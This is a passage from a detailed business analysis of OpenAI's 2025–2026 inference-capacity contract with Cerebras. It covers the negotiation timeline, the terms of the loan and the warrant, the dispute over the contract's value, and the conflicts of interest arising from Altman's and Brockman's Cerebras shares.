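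A supplier also looks better if the customer called first, and Feldman was speaking shortly after Cerebras had gone public. Neither Altman nor Brockman appears to have given a comparable account. In a video for the share sale, Altman called Cerebras's fast-inference service the best in the world at that time, but the contract had already been signed and he had a reason to help the sale. The journalist Weinberg reported in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that the sale would give OpenAI a windfall that could eventually exceed $5 billion.

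### What Cerebras needed from the deal

Cerebras had enough cash during the talks to reject a bad offer and keep selling to Abu Dhabi. Around the end of September, it raised $1.1 billion from private investors, more than 14 times its adjusted loss for all of 2025.

Cerebras would have had trouble going public that way, however. G42 and the university MBZUAI provided 86% of its revenue in 2025, and the university alone accounted for 77.9% of the money customers owed it at the end of the year, according to its prospectus. Investors had seen much the same problem in the 2024 filing, and Cerebras was already preparing another filing. Renaissance Capital dates the new confidential filing to December 22, two days before the OpenAI contract. Cerebras therefore filed with only a term sheet from OpenAI, which suggests that it either was confident of the contract or meant to go public regardless.

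Going public could also help Cerebras win its next big customer after OpenAI by making it a more credible supplier. Feldman said on No Priors that large American companies have historically liked doing business with other public companies, partly because they can see their audited accounts.

The contract was large enough to change Cerebras's valuation. Investors had valued the company at $8.1 billion in the September round, and Cerebras later said the OpenAI deal was worth more than $20 billion. On January 13, the day before the announcement, The Information reported that Cerebras was discussing a new $1 billion round at a valuation of more than $22 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Nvidia's $20 billion payment for Groq's technology had also made fast inference chips look more valuable, so the OpenAI deal may not explain all of the increase.

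The deal would help Cerebras diversify its revenue away from G42, as Reuters wrote in a story carried by ThePrint, but it would also make Cerebras about as dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI's capacity arrives between 2026 and 2028, and each part has a term of three or four years, so the payments could run until 2032. Spread evenly over those seven years, $20 billion comes to about $2.9 billion a year. If all of Cerebras's other revenue stayed at the 2025 level, OpenAI would account for 85% of the total, the same as G42's share in 2024. OpenAI's share will be lower if sales to other customers grow.

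In an interview summarized in Huxiu's *Cerebras完成史上最大半导体IPO CEO谈AI基础设施真实需求与供应链挑战* (2026), Feldman called OpenAI's order a huge advantage rather than a concentration risk, arguing that a company learns to serve big customers by serving the first one well. His argument has some merit, since G42's orders had prepared Cerebras for OpenAI in the same way. But the prospectus includes a long warning about this risk, and OpenAI is the first customer it lists whose loss or reduced demand would harm the business.

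OpenAI also differed from Cerebras's Gulf customers, G42 and MBZUAI, which had made substantial advance payments for their systems. OpenAI had about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and had signed some $600 billion of cloud contracts, and some analysts doubted that it could pay for everything it had ordered. Altman answered that the commitments were phased and that revenue growth would cover them. Cerebras was therefore betting on OpenAI's growth as well as on its own ability to deliver.

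Cerebras's ability to supply OpenAI was less certain than Feldman suggested in January, when he said the company had more than enough capacity for OpenAI's needs. In May he said on No Priors that Cerebras would try to increase manufacturing tenfold during the year, about as fast as any hardware company ever had. According to the prospectus, OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion to speed up engineering, manufacturing and data center expansion. Cerebras had enough money that it wasn't desperate for a deal, but it probably needed OpenAI's financial help to fill the order.

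### Four weeks to a contract

Feldman said in January 2026 that the companies had signed the term sheet just before Thanksgiving, and in May he specified the night before, November 26, 2025. Neither company has published the term sheet, and it is unclear how much of it was binding.

Feldman then dated the full contract to December 24. The Cerebras prospectus gives only the month, but the warrant it describes supports his date. Cerebras issued OpenAI this warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, when the companies signed the contract. It expires no later than December 24, 2035, exactly ten years after the date Feldman gave. The Information, citing securities filings, also dates the contract to December 24.

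The companies went from the term sheet to a signed contract in 28 days. Feldman has called it four weeks, four and a half weeks and 24 days, and the 24-day figure has spread because the podcast summary used it as a headline. This period covers only the drafting of the contract. If the talks began around August 5, when OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, the companies took 141 days to reach a signed contract, including 113 to reach the term sheet.

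Even so, four weeks was fast for a contract of this size. Cerebras signed a term sheet with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in March 2026. On May 11, at least 41 days later, it warned investors that the two companies still had to negotiate the definitive agreements. The comparison is imperfect, because important parts of the AWS term sheet were already binding and the two sides may not have been in a hurry. Feldman attributed the speed of the OpenAI deal to hard work, saying that people negotiated seven days a week and that several law firms were involved. He also thought the whole market had become faster because everyone was struggling to meet demand.

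Both companies had reasons to hurry. Cerebras wanted to go public in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI wanted the first machines that year. OpenAI may also have worried that another company would buy Cerebras, which Nvidia had already approached about an acquisition. No published account gives this as a motive, though.

News of Nvidia's deal with Groq also broke on Christmas Eve. The Information presents the two deals as the start of a very lucrative period for makers of inference chips. But the timing may have cost Cerebras money. With Groq no longer a rival, Cerebras could have asked OpenAI for better terms, but it signed that same day. The Groq deal could have affected the price only if the negotiators had heard about it in advance.

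BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc*, a list of the contracts filed with the prospectus, includes a secured promissory note (a written promise to repay a loan) from Cerebras dated January 5, 2026. The note is almost certainly for OpenAI's $1 billion loan, which is subject to a secured promissory note according to the prospectus. So the companies were still completing some of the financing twelve days after the main signing, which may be one reason they waited until mid-January to announce the deal.

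Feldman kept making public appearances in the meantime. In an interview that TBPN Digest dates to January 12, he presented the Groq deal as proof of a market for fast inference. He had already signed a contract that was much better proof, but he could not yet mention it publicly.

### The announcement

On January 14, the companies issued a joint statement and each published a post. They disclosed the order's size and schedule but not the price. The two posts also omitted the loan and the warrant, and investors got the details from the prospectus that spring.

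The two posts contain the same quotation from Sachin Katti about a "resilient portfolio" but otherwise give different impressions of the deal. OpenAI kept its post short and practical. It made the case for speed and said that it would add the Cerebras capacity to its existing systems in phases, but did not mention the history of the relationship. Readers could easily have concluded that Cerebras was one more supplier, which is a fair description given the much larger orders OpenAI had placed elsewhere.

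Cerebras described the same order as the largest high-speed inference deployment in the world, though none of it was yet in place. The company predicted that its technology would reach hundreds of millions of people and eventually billions, and compared the arrival of fast AI with the change from dial-up internet to broadband. The post ends with a notice that such statements are expectations and that Cerebras takes no responsibility for their accuracy. Such notices are routine, but this one was especially useful to Cerebras because it had filed for a share sale three weeks before.

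Brockman, who had wanted to merge with Cerebras in 2017, said the deal would help speed up ChatGPT, Bloomberg reported. That was better publicity than mentioning coding, the much smaller market that Katti and Altman stressed to reporters.

The joint statement covered earlier history than OpenAI's own post. According to The Edge Singapore, the companies wrote that they had been exploring a collaboration since 2017, and that gpt-oss-120b had run 15 times faster on Cerebras than on "conventional hardware." OpenAI thereby endorsed a figure that Cerebras itself had lowered two months earlier, to about five times, when comparing its speed with the best GPU service.

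### Did it begin in 2017, in August or in the fall?

Accounts published on the day of the announcement gave different starting dates for the talks. According to Reuters, Feldman said they began in August, after Cerebras showed what it could do with OpenAI's open models, and that months of negotiations followed. Other coverage dated the negotiations to the fall. In its own post, Cerebras went back to 2017 and referred to a decade. In May, Feldman also mentioned the call in the middle of summer.

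These dates fit together if they refer to different things:

- **2017** is when the companies first considered working together. Cerebras reached a full decade only by counting from around the time the two companies were founded.
- **The middle of summer 2025** is when Altman, by Feldman's account, first expressed interest in fast inference. This could mean July or early August.
- **August 2025** is when the talks that led to the contract began.
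- **The fall of 2025** is probably when the companies started discussing commercial terms, after OpenAI had seen some test results.

The order of events in the summer is less certain because Feldman said only that Altman called in the "middle of summer." If Altman called in July, he was already interested before the public launch of gpt-oss on August 5, and the demonstration only confirmed his interest. He could have heard about the model's speed from his own engineers by then, since Cerebras had almost certainly received it before its release. If he called in August, the launch may have prompted him.

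Each starting point also suited the people who used it. Dating the talks to August and the gpt-oss work implied that Cerebras had won the order on performance, which would appeal to other potential customers. The longer history suggested that OpenAI had respected Cerebras as a partner for years, and it helped Cerebras, which was about to go public, explain why such an important customer had arrived so late.

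OpenAI had less to gain from mentioning the history. Musk's lawsuit was due to go to trial that spring, and the 2017 merger plan was part of the dispute over whether OpenAI's founders had wanted a for-profit company. A post about response times let OpenAI avoid both that subject and Altman's early investment in Cerebras. But OpenAI can't have been determined to hide the connection, since it agreed to a joint statement that mentioned 2017.

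## What did the two companies agree to?

OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras for more than $20 billion, with an option on another 1,250 megawatts. Cerebras agreed to house and run the machines and to turn away certain OpenAI competitors. OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion and received a warrant for up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares at almost no cost. The price probably didn't change after the signing, which would mean the January reports of a deal worth more than $10 billion understated it.

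The best public account of the terms is in the prospectus Cerebras filed in May 2026. Cerebras also filed the contract, but left out passages it treats as confidential.

### How much capacity, and when

OpenAI must buy the 750 megawatts, and Cerebras must supply them. The commitment is take-or-pay, so OpenAI pays for capacity once Cerebras has delivered it, even if the capacity goes unused.

Cerebras expects to deliver the capacity in installments from 2026 through 2028. OpenAI takes each installment for three or four years and can extend that to a total of five. OpenAI's use of the machines could therefore end as early as 2029 for the first installment and as late as 2033 for the last.

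An even schedule would be 250 megawatts a year. In the prospectus, Cerebras treats the "initial 250 MW" as a separate block for some purposes, but it describes the overall schedule only as installments over the three years. As a rough check, Cerebras's accounts show $24.6 billion of contracted revenue not yet earned at the end of 2025, a "significant amount" of it from OpenAI. Cerebras expected to record about 15% of this, or $3.7 billion, by the end of 2027, another 43% in 2028 and 2029, and the rest later.

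If OpenAI pays $20 billion for 750 megawatts over an average of three and a half years, each megawatt brings in about $7.6 million a year. Installing 250 megawatts in the middle of each year would bring in $3.8 billion in revenue by the end of 2027. That is slightly more than Cerebras expected from all its long contracts, including those with other customers. So Cerebras probably planned either to install less than 250 megawatts a year at first or to install most of each year's capacity in the second half.

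The option covers another 1.25 gigawatts, to be installed by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. The companies would still have to agree on delivery dates. At the same price per megawatt, the extra capacity would cost OpenAI about $33 billion, but it has no obligation to buy any of it. If the agreement is described as a 2-gigawatt deal, more than half of that capacity is therefore optional.

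### Who builds and pays for the data centers

Under the agreement, Cerebras is responsible for building or leasing the data centers, according to Digibangla Tech's *OpenAI Strikes Over $10bn Computing Deal with Cerebras* (2026), which cites Reuters. When the deal became public, The Decoder reported that Cerebras was building several data centers in North America and Europe. In May, the company was using space in other firms' data centers in the United States and Canada and was expanding to other countries.

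Cerebras told investors that its mix of hardware and cloud revenue would depend partly on what OpenAI chose, so OpenAI may be able to take some of the capacity as machines instead of a hosted service.

OpenAI pays Cerebras a fee for the computing and reimburses certain data center costs, including rent, security, electricity and fitting out the buildings. OpenAI will therefore bear at least part of any increase in electricity prices.

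The reimbursements will increase Cerebras's revenue without increasing its profit. If Cerebras pays a landlord $100 and OpenAI reimburses it, Cerebras records $100 of extra revenue and $100 of extra costs. This is one reason the company expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, to fall well below the 39% it reported for 2025. Another is the extra cost it expected from getting so much capacity ready quickly.

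The greater risk for Cerebras is that its leases last longer than OpenAI's commitment. In March 2026, it signed a lease for a data center in Canada that will cost at least $2.2 billion over ten years. Cerebras didn't say which customer the site was for. If it is for OpenAI, and OpenAI leaves after three years, Cerebras will have to find another customer for the machines or pay about $1.5 billion in rent for the remaining seven years itself. Cerebras warned that its data center contracts are hard to end early and often carry large penalties.

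### What happens if Cerebras is late

Cerebras must deliver minimum amounts of capacity in a specified number of data centers by specified dates, unless the two companies agree otherwise. If it misses those dates, or if its service falls short by more than a certain amount, OpenAI can end part or all of the agreement.

Cerebras has promised OpenAI fixed dates, but many possible causes of delay are outside its control. It buys almost all its manufacturing and components through individual purchase orders, and its suppliers have not promised it any particular capacity. Data centers could also cause delays. Cerebras told investors that it had already had disputes with data center providers, and that late buildings and breakdowns had cost it money.

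The right to cancel also strengthens OpenAI's position if Cerebras's chips become less competitive. Suppose GPUs have become much faster by 2028 and Cerebras misses a deadline. OpenAI could then cancel the late capacity and buy GPUs, or threaten to cancel and ask for a lower price. If Cerebras delivers on time, OpenAI has to keep paying even if it would rather have GPUs.

If the agreement ends, Cerebras could also have to repay its loan from OpenAI at once. The only exception is if it ends because OpenAI seriously breached it and failed to fix the breach.

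### The ban on supplying competitors

The agreement restricts Cerebras from supporting, working with or selling certain products and services to certain named competitors of OpenAI. Cerebras did not name these competitors in its warning to investors, but wrote that it might lose business with "major technology companies that are leading participants in the AI industry" because of the restrictions in its customer contracts. Anthropic and Google are the obvious candidates, though that is a guess.

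This is a limited version of the exclusive access that Sutskever wanted in 2017. OpenAI got Cerebras to keep some products from some competitors, while Cerebras remained free to sell to everyone else.

The ban could be expensive for Cerebras. The companies most likely to place another order as large as OpenAI's are other developers of leading AI models, and some of them are presumably on the list. Cerebras acknowledged that the restrictions limit its ability to find other customers, which makes it harder to reduce its dependence on OpenAI.

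Despite the ban, Cerebras agreed to put its machines in AWS's data centers. AWS rents out models from several developers, including Anthropic. It is unclear whether AWS could run a banned competitor's model on Cerebras machines. Cerebras also gave AWS some exclusivity.

### Joint design of models and chips

Cerebras's founders wrote in the prospectus that the two companies had agreed to "co-design future models for future Cerebras hardware." The final version, which Cerebras (2026) issued two days later, has the same sentence. The description of the contract mentions only "collaboration on engineering development and integrations" and does not specify a model, chip or deadline.

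Joint design could still make a real difference, because a model's shape affects how well it runs on a wafer. Each WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory, so an 85-gigabyte model fits on two wafers, while a 90-gigabyte model needs a third. If OpenAI's researchers know this early enough, they can choose a size that fits on two. Cerebras's engineers could plan the memory and connections of their next chip around the models OpenAI expects to build.

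The founders' wording suggests that OpenAI will adapt its models to Cerebras's chips, but OpenAI has little reason to adapt them extensively. It runs most of its inference on Nvidia's GPUs and has designed its own chip, so a model that worked well only on Cerebras machines would be of limited use. Smaller models built for speed are better candidates for this kind of adaptation.

### The $1 billion loan

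OpenAI pays its fees only as Cerebras delivers capacity, so the loan, which arrived in January 2026, reduced the amount Cerebras needed from other sources for the first machines.

Cerebras pays 6% interest a year, which is $60 million a year while it owes the full amount. It starts repaying after it has delivered the first 250 megawatts, in equal installments over three years, and has to finish by the end of 2032. It can repay early without a penalty.

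Cerebras can repay the loan in cash, by supplying OpenAI with computing capacity, hardware or other services, or by transferring certain assets. OpenAI waives the interest on any part that Cerebras repays without cash.

The waiver could save Cerebras about $180 million in interest. Cerebras would owe that much if it finished the first 250 megawatts at the end of 2026 and then repaid a third of the loan in cash at the end of each of the next three years. If it repaid everything in capacity, it would pay no interest. At $20 billion for 750 megawatts, $1 billion buys about 37.5 megawatts, or 5% of the order.

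A loan repaid in computing capacity is effectively an advance payment. OpenAI pays $1 billion in 2026 and gets $1 billion of computing later. G42 and MBZUAI had also paid Cerebras in advance, so the company had financed its growth this way before.

Even at the full 6%, the interest rate was reasonable for a company with Cerebras's record of losses. In its 2025 accounts, Cerebras used an average rate of 8.6% to calculate the present value of its leases. Companies often base that rate on what they would pay to borrow, so OpenAI's loan was probably cheaper than the alternatives.

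OpenAI protected itself by making the loan secured. The money sits in a bank account that Cerebras normally controls. If the agreement ends early or certain other events occur, OpenAI can tell the bank to stop following Cerebras's instructions and can decide what happens to the money. This protects only money Cerebras has not yet spent.

### The warrant

The warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 for all of them. At $185, the price at which Cerebras sold shares to the public in May 2026, those shares would be worth about $6.2 billion.

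OpenAI doesn't get the shares all at once. The table shows the conditions Cerebras set, with values at two share prices. Private investors paid $36.23 a share in the fall of 2025, shortly before the contract.

| Condition | Shares | Value at $36.23 | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan (met in January 2026) | 4,459,337 | $162 million | $825 million |
| Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI makes certain payments | 5,574,171 | $202 million | $1,031 million |
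| Agreed delivery dates for computing capacity | 23,411,518 | $848 million | $4,331 million |
| **Total** | **33,445,026** | **$1,212 million** | **$6,187 million** |

At the last price that private investors had paid, the stock Cerebras offered in December 2025 was worth about $1.2 billion, and most of it was offered only in return for large orders. That value is probably a little high, because the investors bought preferred shares, which carry extra rights. The stock was worth $6.2 billion only after the share price rose fivefold in about seven months, partly because of the OpenAI contract.

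The first part of the warrant made the loan cost Cerebras much more than the 6% interest. Cerebras sold shares privately at $89.02 in January 2026, the month it received the loan. At that price, the 4,459,337 shares that vested were worth about $397 million, more than twice the $180 million of interest in the example above. Not all of this was a cost of the loan, though, because Cerebras was also using the warrant to pay for the order.

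The second condition was easy to meet. It required Cerebras's average share price over 30 days, multiplied by its total number of shares, to reach $40 billion. With about 219 million shares after the public sale, that meant an average of about $183 a share. The sale price was already $2 higher, so the condition would be met if the price held for 30 days.

The third part, 70% of the total, depends on how much capacity OpenAI buys. OpenAI gets all of it only if it uses the whole option and buys 2 gigawatts. Cerebras did not give a simple figure for the committed 750 megawatts alone. If these shares vest in proportion to capacity, that order would bring OpenAI about 8.8 million of them. With the first two parts, the total would be 18.8 million shares, worth about $3.5 billion at $185 each. OpenAI has since bought some of its shares.

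The prospectus ties this part to "committed delivery dates," which may mean that OpenAI's shares vest on schedule even if Cerebras's machines arrive late. The warrant expires soon after OpenAI has no more purchases or payments to make under the agreement, so OpenAI can't cancel everything and wait for the remaining shares to vest.

The shares carry no votes. If OpenAI received all of them, it would own about 13% of Cerebras but could not vote for its directors unless it converted them, one for one, into ordinary shares with one vote each. The founders and early investors hold shares with 20 votes each. OpenAI can also require Cerebras to register the shares so that it can sell them to the public.

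Other customers received warrants too. G42 bought about 3.5 million shares at one cent each under two warrants. AWS got much worse terms, with the right to buy up to 2.7 million shares at $100 each. At $185 a share, its warrant would be worth about $229 million, less than 4% of the value of OpenAI's. Cerebras agreed terms with AWS in March 2026, when it already had OpenAI as a customer and no longer needed to be so generous.

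### Was the deal worth $10 billion or $20 billion?

On January 14, newspapers reported that the deal was worth more than $10 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported the figure first, according to *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras to Secure AI Computing Power*, and Reuters attributed it to people familiar with the matter. In April, The Information reported that OpenAI's commitment had doubled. In May, the founders of Cerebras wrote that the deal announced in January was "valued at more than $20 billion."

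A doubling could mean that OpenAI had ordered more in the meantime, but the evidence is against this:

- **The capacity is the same.** OpenAI announced 750 megawatts in January, and Cerebras still gave 750 as the committed amount in May. OpenAI had not turned any of its 1.25-gigawatt option into a firm order.
- **The money was already in the accounts.** Cerebras had $24.6 billion of unearned revenue under contract on December 31, 2025, a week after the signing. If the OpenAI contract had been worth only $10 billion, other customers would have accounted for more than $14 billion, or 28 times Cerebras's total revenue for 2025.
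- **Cerebras reported no change.** Its accounts list important events up to March 31, 2026. They include the loan and the agreement with AWS, but no new terms with OpenAI. The prospectus also lists a single agreement with OpenAI, dated December 24, and no amendment to it.

The contract was almost certainly worth about $20 billion when the companies signed it. The first reports, of more than $10 billion, were technically correct, but the figure they gave was only about half the real one.

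It is unclear why the first figure was so low. The sources may have counted only what OpenAI would pay during the three years of deliveries. If 250 megawatts were installed in the middle of each year, OpenAI would owe about $8.6 billion by the end of 2028 and the rest later. That is fairly close to $10 billion, and several January reports described the deal as a purchase over three years. Someone may also have given reporters a cautious minimum.

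The $24.6 billion includes other customers' contracts, so OpenAI's share of it must be smaller. It also includes data center reimbursements, but only for the first 250 megawatts, because Cerebras could not predict the rest well enough to count them. OpenAI's total bill could therefore exceed $24.6 billion once it has paid the rent and electricity for the other 500 megawatts.

### The price per megawatt

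At $20 billion, OpenAI is paying about $26.7 million per megawatt, which is $8.9 million a year over three years or $6.7 million a year over four. Comparing Cerebras with GPUs using the January figure of $10 billion would have understated Cerebras's price by half.

The warrant lowers OpenAI's effective price. If OpenAI buys only the 750 megawatts and receives 18.8 million shares, the shares are worth about 3% of the contract at the fall 2025 price and 17% at the share-sale price of $185. At the higher price, the net cost falls to about $22 million per megawatt. These estimates assume that the last part of the warrant vests in proportion to capacity, and the actual saving depends on what the shares are worth when OpenAI sells them.

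In its accounts, Cerebras has to subtract the warrant's value from revenue over time, as if it had given OpenAI a discount. OpenAI still pays the full invoice in cash, so Cerebras will report less revenue from the computing than it collects.

Altman's plan for 30 gigawatts at $1.4 trillion comes to about $47 million per megawatt, much more than Cerebras is charging. This doesn't show that Cerebras was a bargain, because Altman's plan covers a different mix of purchases, perhaps over a longer period, while OpenAI is renting Cerebras's machines for only a few years.

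### Are the two companies financing each other?

The main criticism of the deal is that it is circular. OpenAI lends Cerebras money to build machines that OpenAI will rent. Cerebras gives OpenAI shares, and OpenAI's order makes those shares more valuable. OpenAI can then sell the shares to pay Cerebras. Outside investors see a $20 billion order, but Cerebras's own shareholders fund part of it, because their stakes shrink when OpenAI receives its shares. Weinberg's article on OpenAI's windfall makes a related point.

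The first two parts of the warrant come to about 10 million shares, worth $1.9 billion at the sale price of $185 each. Cerebras expected to earn at most $3.7 billion from OpenAI by the end of 2027. If OpenAI sold those shares at the sale price, it could cover at least half of that bill without using its own revenue.

Cerebras defended the loan in its prospectus, writing that money from OpenAI and from Cerebras's customers in Abu Dhabi had reduced its need for working capital. It isn't unusual for a customer to pay in advance for equipment that a small supplier can't afford to build. The loan is also less worrying because the customer lent to the supplier. Circular deals are most dangerous when a supplier lends money to a customer that couldn't otherwise pay, because the supplier is then creating its own sales. Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI, its own customer, was open to that objection.

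The criticism is also weaker when applied to the whole contract. The loan is about 5% of the price, and the shares for the committed order would cover perhaps 17% at $185 a share. OpenAI has to pay the remaining $16.5 billion or so, plus the data center costs, from other sources. Whether OpenAI's revenue grows as Altman expects therefore matters more to Cerebras than the warrant does.

Still, the arrangement ties the two companies' finances together. If OpenAI ran short of money, Cerebras would lose most of its expected revenue while still owing rent on its data centers. Cerebras's share price would probably fall sharply, reducing the value of OpenAI's stake just when OpenAI most needed to sell it.

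## Did the Cerebras shares held by OpenAI's leaders create a conflict of interest?

The shares created a conflict of interest, whatever OpenAI's leaders decided, because they stood to gain personally from a deal they were supposed to judge on OpenAI's behalf. Brockman owned Cerebras shares while OpenAI was considering buying the company, and both he and Altman owned them when OpenAI signed its contract in December 2025. There is little evidence that the shares changed either decision, since the stakes were small and OpenAI had good reasons to want the chips. How OpenAI's board dealt with the conflict is not public.

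### What Altman and Brockman held

The size of the two stakes became public through Musk's lawsuit. Altman had 89,373 shares, according to *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* (Fahrutdinov, 2026), which draws on a Business Insider report about the court documents. Brockman had roughly 77,000 shares in late 2025, according to The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*, while other reports give 78,000. SiliconANGLE (2026) valued his stake at $14.4 million at the share-sale price of $185, which implies about 77,800 shares.

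| Share price | Altman's stake | Brockman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| $36.23 (private round, fall 2025) | $3.2 million | $2.8 million |
| $89.02 (private round, January 2026) | $8.0 million | $6.9 million |
| $185 (public sale, May 2026) | $16.5 million | $14.4 million |
| $350 (first trade, May 14, 2026) | $31.3 million | $27.2 million |

Together, they owned less than 0.1% of Cerebras after the public sale. *OpenAI's cozy partner Cerebras is on track for a blockbuster IPO* reports that the largest shareholders in the company's securities filing each have more than 5%, but that its website names Altman and Brockman in a long list of angel investors, people who put their own money into young companies. Their involvement was therefore public by 2026, but the amounts were not.

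Fahrutdinov reports that Altman first invested in Cerebras in 2017, and Glitchwire gives the same year for Brockman. Neither gives a month or a purchase price. The month matters because OpenAI's leaders were discussing a merger with Cerebras by July 2017. If Brockman invested before then, he proposed that OpenAI merge with a company he partly owned. If he invested afterward, he bought shares knowing that OpenAI might make an offer for the company, which would arguably be worse.

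Cerebras also lists as investors two other people close to the decisions, Sutskever and OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo, according to Russell in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The sizes of their stakes and the dates they invested do not appear to be public. Sutskever's date matters as much as Brockman's because Sutskever wrote the July 2017 email that made the technical case for Cerebras.

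### What Brockman said in court

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about his investments on May 4, 2026. Altman's investments in OpenAI's business partners had already faced a lot of scrutiny, but Brockman's had received less attention until that day, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Molo went through four companies on Brockman's financial disclosures that had deals with OpenAI: Cerebras, the payments company Stripe, the cloud company CoreWeave and the fusion start-up Helion.

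Brockman told the court that he had owned Cerebras shares "during various moments when OpenAI discussed buying the chipmaker," in the words of Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). These could be July and September 2017, when the founders mentioned a merger and then a purchase in their messages, or they could include later talks that are otherwise unknown.

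Molo then pointed out that Cerebras's valuation had risen to $23 billion and asked Brockman whether OpenAI's supply contract had made his shares more valuable. Brockman admitted that it was possible, Lopatto and Lawler reported. He also said that he had taken part in OpenAI's discussions about its deals with Cerebras and CoreWeave, according to *OpenAI's President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026), by a Sherwood News reporter who was in the courtroom. It isn't clear whether he helped negotiate the price of the Cerebras deal or had a say in the final decision.

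Brockman believed that he had disclosed his stakes to Shivon Zilis, but acknowledged that he had offered no proof that he ever disclosed them to Musk. Glitchwire states that neither Brockman nor Altman told Musk. This may be true, but Brockman's lack of proof nine years later is weaker evidence for it than an admission would be.

How much the disclosure to Zilis would help Brockman depends on when he made it. In 2017 she was Musk's liaison with OpenAI, so telling her then would have been close to telling Musk. Telling her after she joined OpenAI's board would have informed one director. But she left the board in 2023, so a disclosure to her would not have reached the directors in office when OpenAI signed with Cerebras unless she or someone else had recorded it.

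Brockman's best-known reply, that the overlap "wasn't something on my mind," comes from Glitchwire, the same weak source that reported his testimony about the merger. Court reports from more established outlets support the rest of the exchange but don't include the quote.

OpenAI's lawyers later tried to introduce evidence about Brockman's Cerebras investment, and Musk's team objected. The lawyers argued about it in a private sidebar with the judge, which Lopatto and Lawler called the first of the trial. OpenAI presumably thought the evidence would help Brockman, but it is unclear what the evidence was or whether the jury saw it. The verdict was based on timing, so it did not settle whether Brockman had acted improperly.

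### Did the shares influence the 2017 merger plan?

The case against Brockman and Sutskever is that OpenAI was a charity, and they wanted it to combine with a company in which at least one of them had invested. A buyer usually pays more than the current value of a start-up's shares, so a purchase could have brought Brockman a quick profit. The founders also never explain in their messages why they preferred a merger to an exclusive supply contract, which would have got OpenAI the chips without buying out Cerebras's shareholders.

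In August 2017, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Local News Matters reported that Molo used the entry to argue that Brockman cared more about getting rich than about OpenAI's mission.

But Brockman was considering whether OpenAI should become a for-profit company, and he and Sutskever proposed that each of them own 11% of it and Musk a bare majority. Under that proposal, if the company had overpaid for Cerebras, Brockman would have borne 11% of the loss. He would have made a net gain only if he had owned more than 11% of Cerebras, which is very unlikely for an angel investor whose stake was 0.04% in 2026, even allowing for the new shares Cerebras issued in the meantime.

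Sutskever and Brockman also objected to Tesla as a buyer, which is hard to explain if they mainly wanted a profit on their Cerebras shares. Tesla could pay much more than OpenAI, so a shareholder looking for a good price would have welcomed it.

Sutskever's technical argument also makes sense without any personal motive, given how far OpenAI was behind Google in computing power. He questioned whether Cerebras's claims were real, which he had no need to do if he was trying to push the deal through. None of the investors made any money from the merger, since it never took place. Brockman should still have told Musk about his shares, because Musk was paying most of OpenAI's bills and would have had to approve or finance any purchase.

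### Did they influence the supply contract?

The contract is more concerning because Altman's and Brockman's shares rose in value after OpenAI signed it. Between the private funding rounds of fall 2025 and January 2026, Altman's stake gained about $4.7 million and Brockman's about $4.1 million. Nvidia's deal with Groq may account for some of the increase.

Feldman says Altman also started the talks. If so, Altman helped choose which supplier OpenAI would consider, even if he stepped aside later.

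Even a small personal stake can lead to an expensive decision. If owning Cerebras shares made OpenAI's leaders bargain slightly less hard, and OpenAI paid 1% more than it needed to on a $20 billion contract, the extra cost would be $200 million, more than six times the value of both men's shares at the public sale. There is no evidence that this happened, but this risk is why organizations ask conflicted executives to step aside even when they have little to gain.

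Brockman had a much stronger financial reason to get OpenAI a good deal than to favor Cerebras. His stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, about 2,000 times the value of his Cerebras shares at the public sale. If a bad contract had reduced OpenAI's value by 0.05%, he would have lost $15 million, more than those shares were worth.

This argument is weaker for Altman. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, though Molo challenged him at the trial for not mentioning an indirect interest through another company, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Unless his position has changed, he has much less to lose from a bad contract than Brockman does. But Cerebras was also a tiny part of his wealth. His stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI came to more than $2 billion, GeekWire reported, and his Cerebras shares made up less than 1% of that even at the public-sale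 price. His stake in Stripe, worth $600 million according to *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, is a much greater reason for concern about conflicts of interest.

OpenAI's reasons for buying, above all its need for faster answers in coding, are the best evidence that the contract was more than a favor to Altman. The Information described the deal as a way to reduce OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia and possibly its computing costs. Nvidia, which had no reason to do Altman a favor, also thought Cerebras was worth approaching about an acquisition. This evidence explains why OpenAI would want a supplier like Cerebras, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI paid the right price.

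OpenAI's warrant for up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares is separate from its leaders' personal holdings, and any profit on it goes to OpenAI. If Cerebras's share price rises by $1, the warrant gains $33.4 million in value if fully vested, while Altman's holdings gain about $89,000 and Brockman's about $78,000.

The warrant is also some evidence that OpenAI bargained hard, even though it reduces Altman's and Brockman's own percentage stakes in Cerebras. OpenAI had already won a similar arrangement from AMD in 2025, for up to 10% of AMD's shares, depending on deliveries and AMD's share price, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026).

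However, the warrant makes Altman's later behavior harder to interpret. He praised Cerebras in a video for its share sale, and Weinberg said OpenAI's stake gave him a strong incentive to do so. Altman was helping OpenAI, but he was also promoting shares he owned.

### How did OpenAI's board handle the conflict?

OpenAI's directors had argued about Altman's investments before. When the board fired him in November 2023, some directors felt he had disclosed too little about his start-ups for them to know how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals, according to *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*. After he returned, a new board set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts of interest among directors and officers. The board also strengthened its policy on such conflicts but never disclosed the details.

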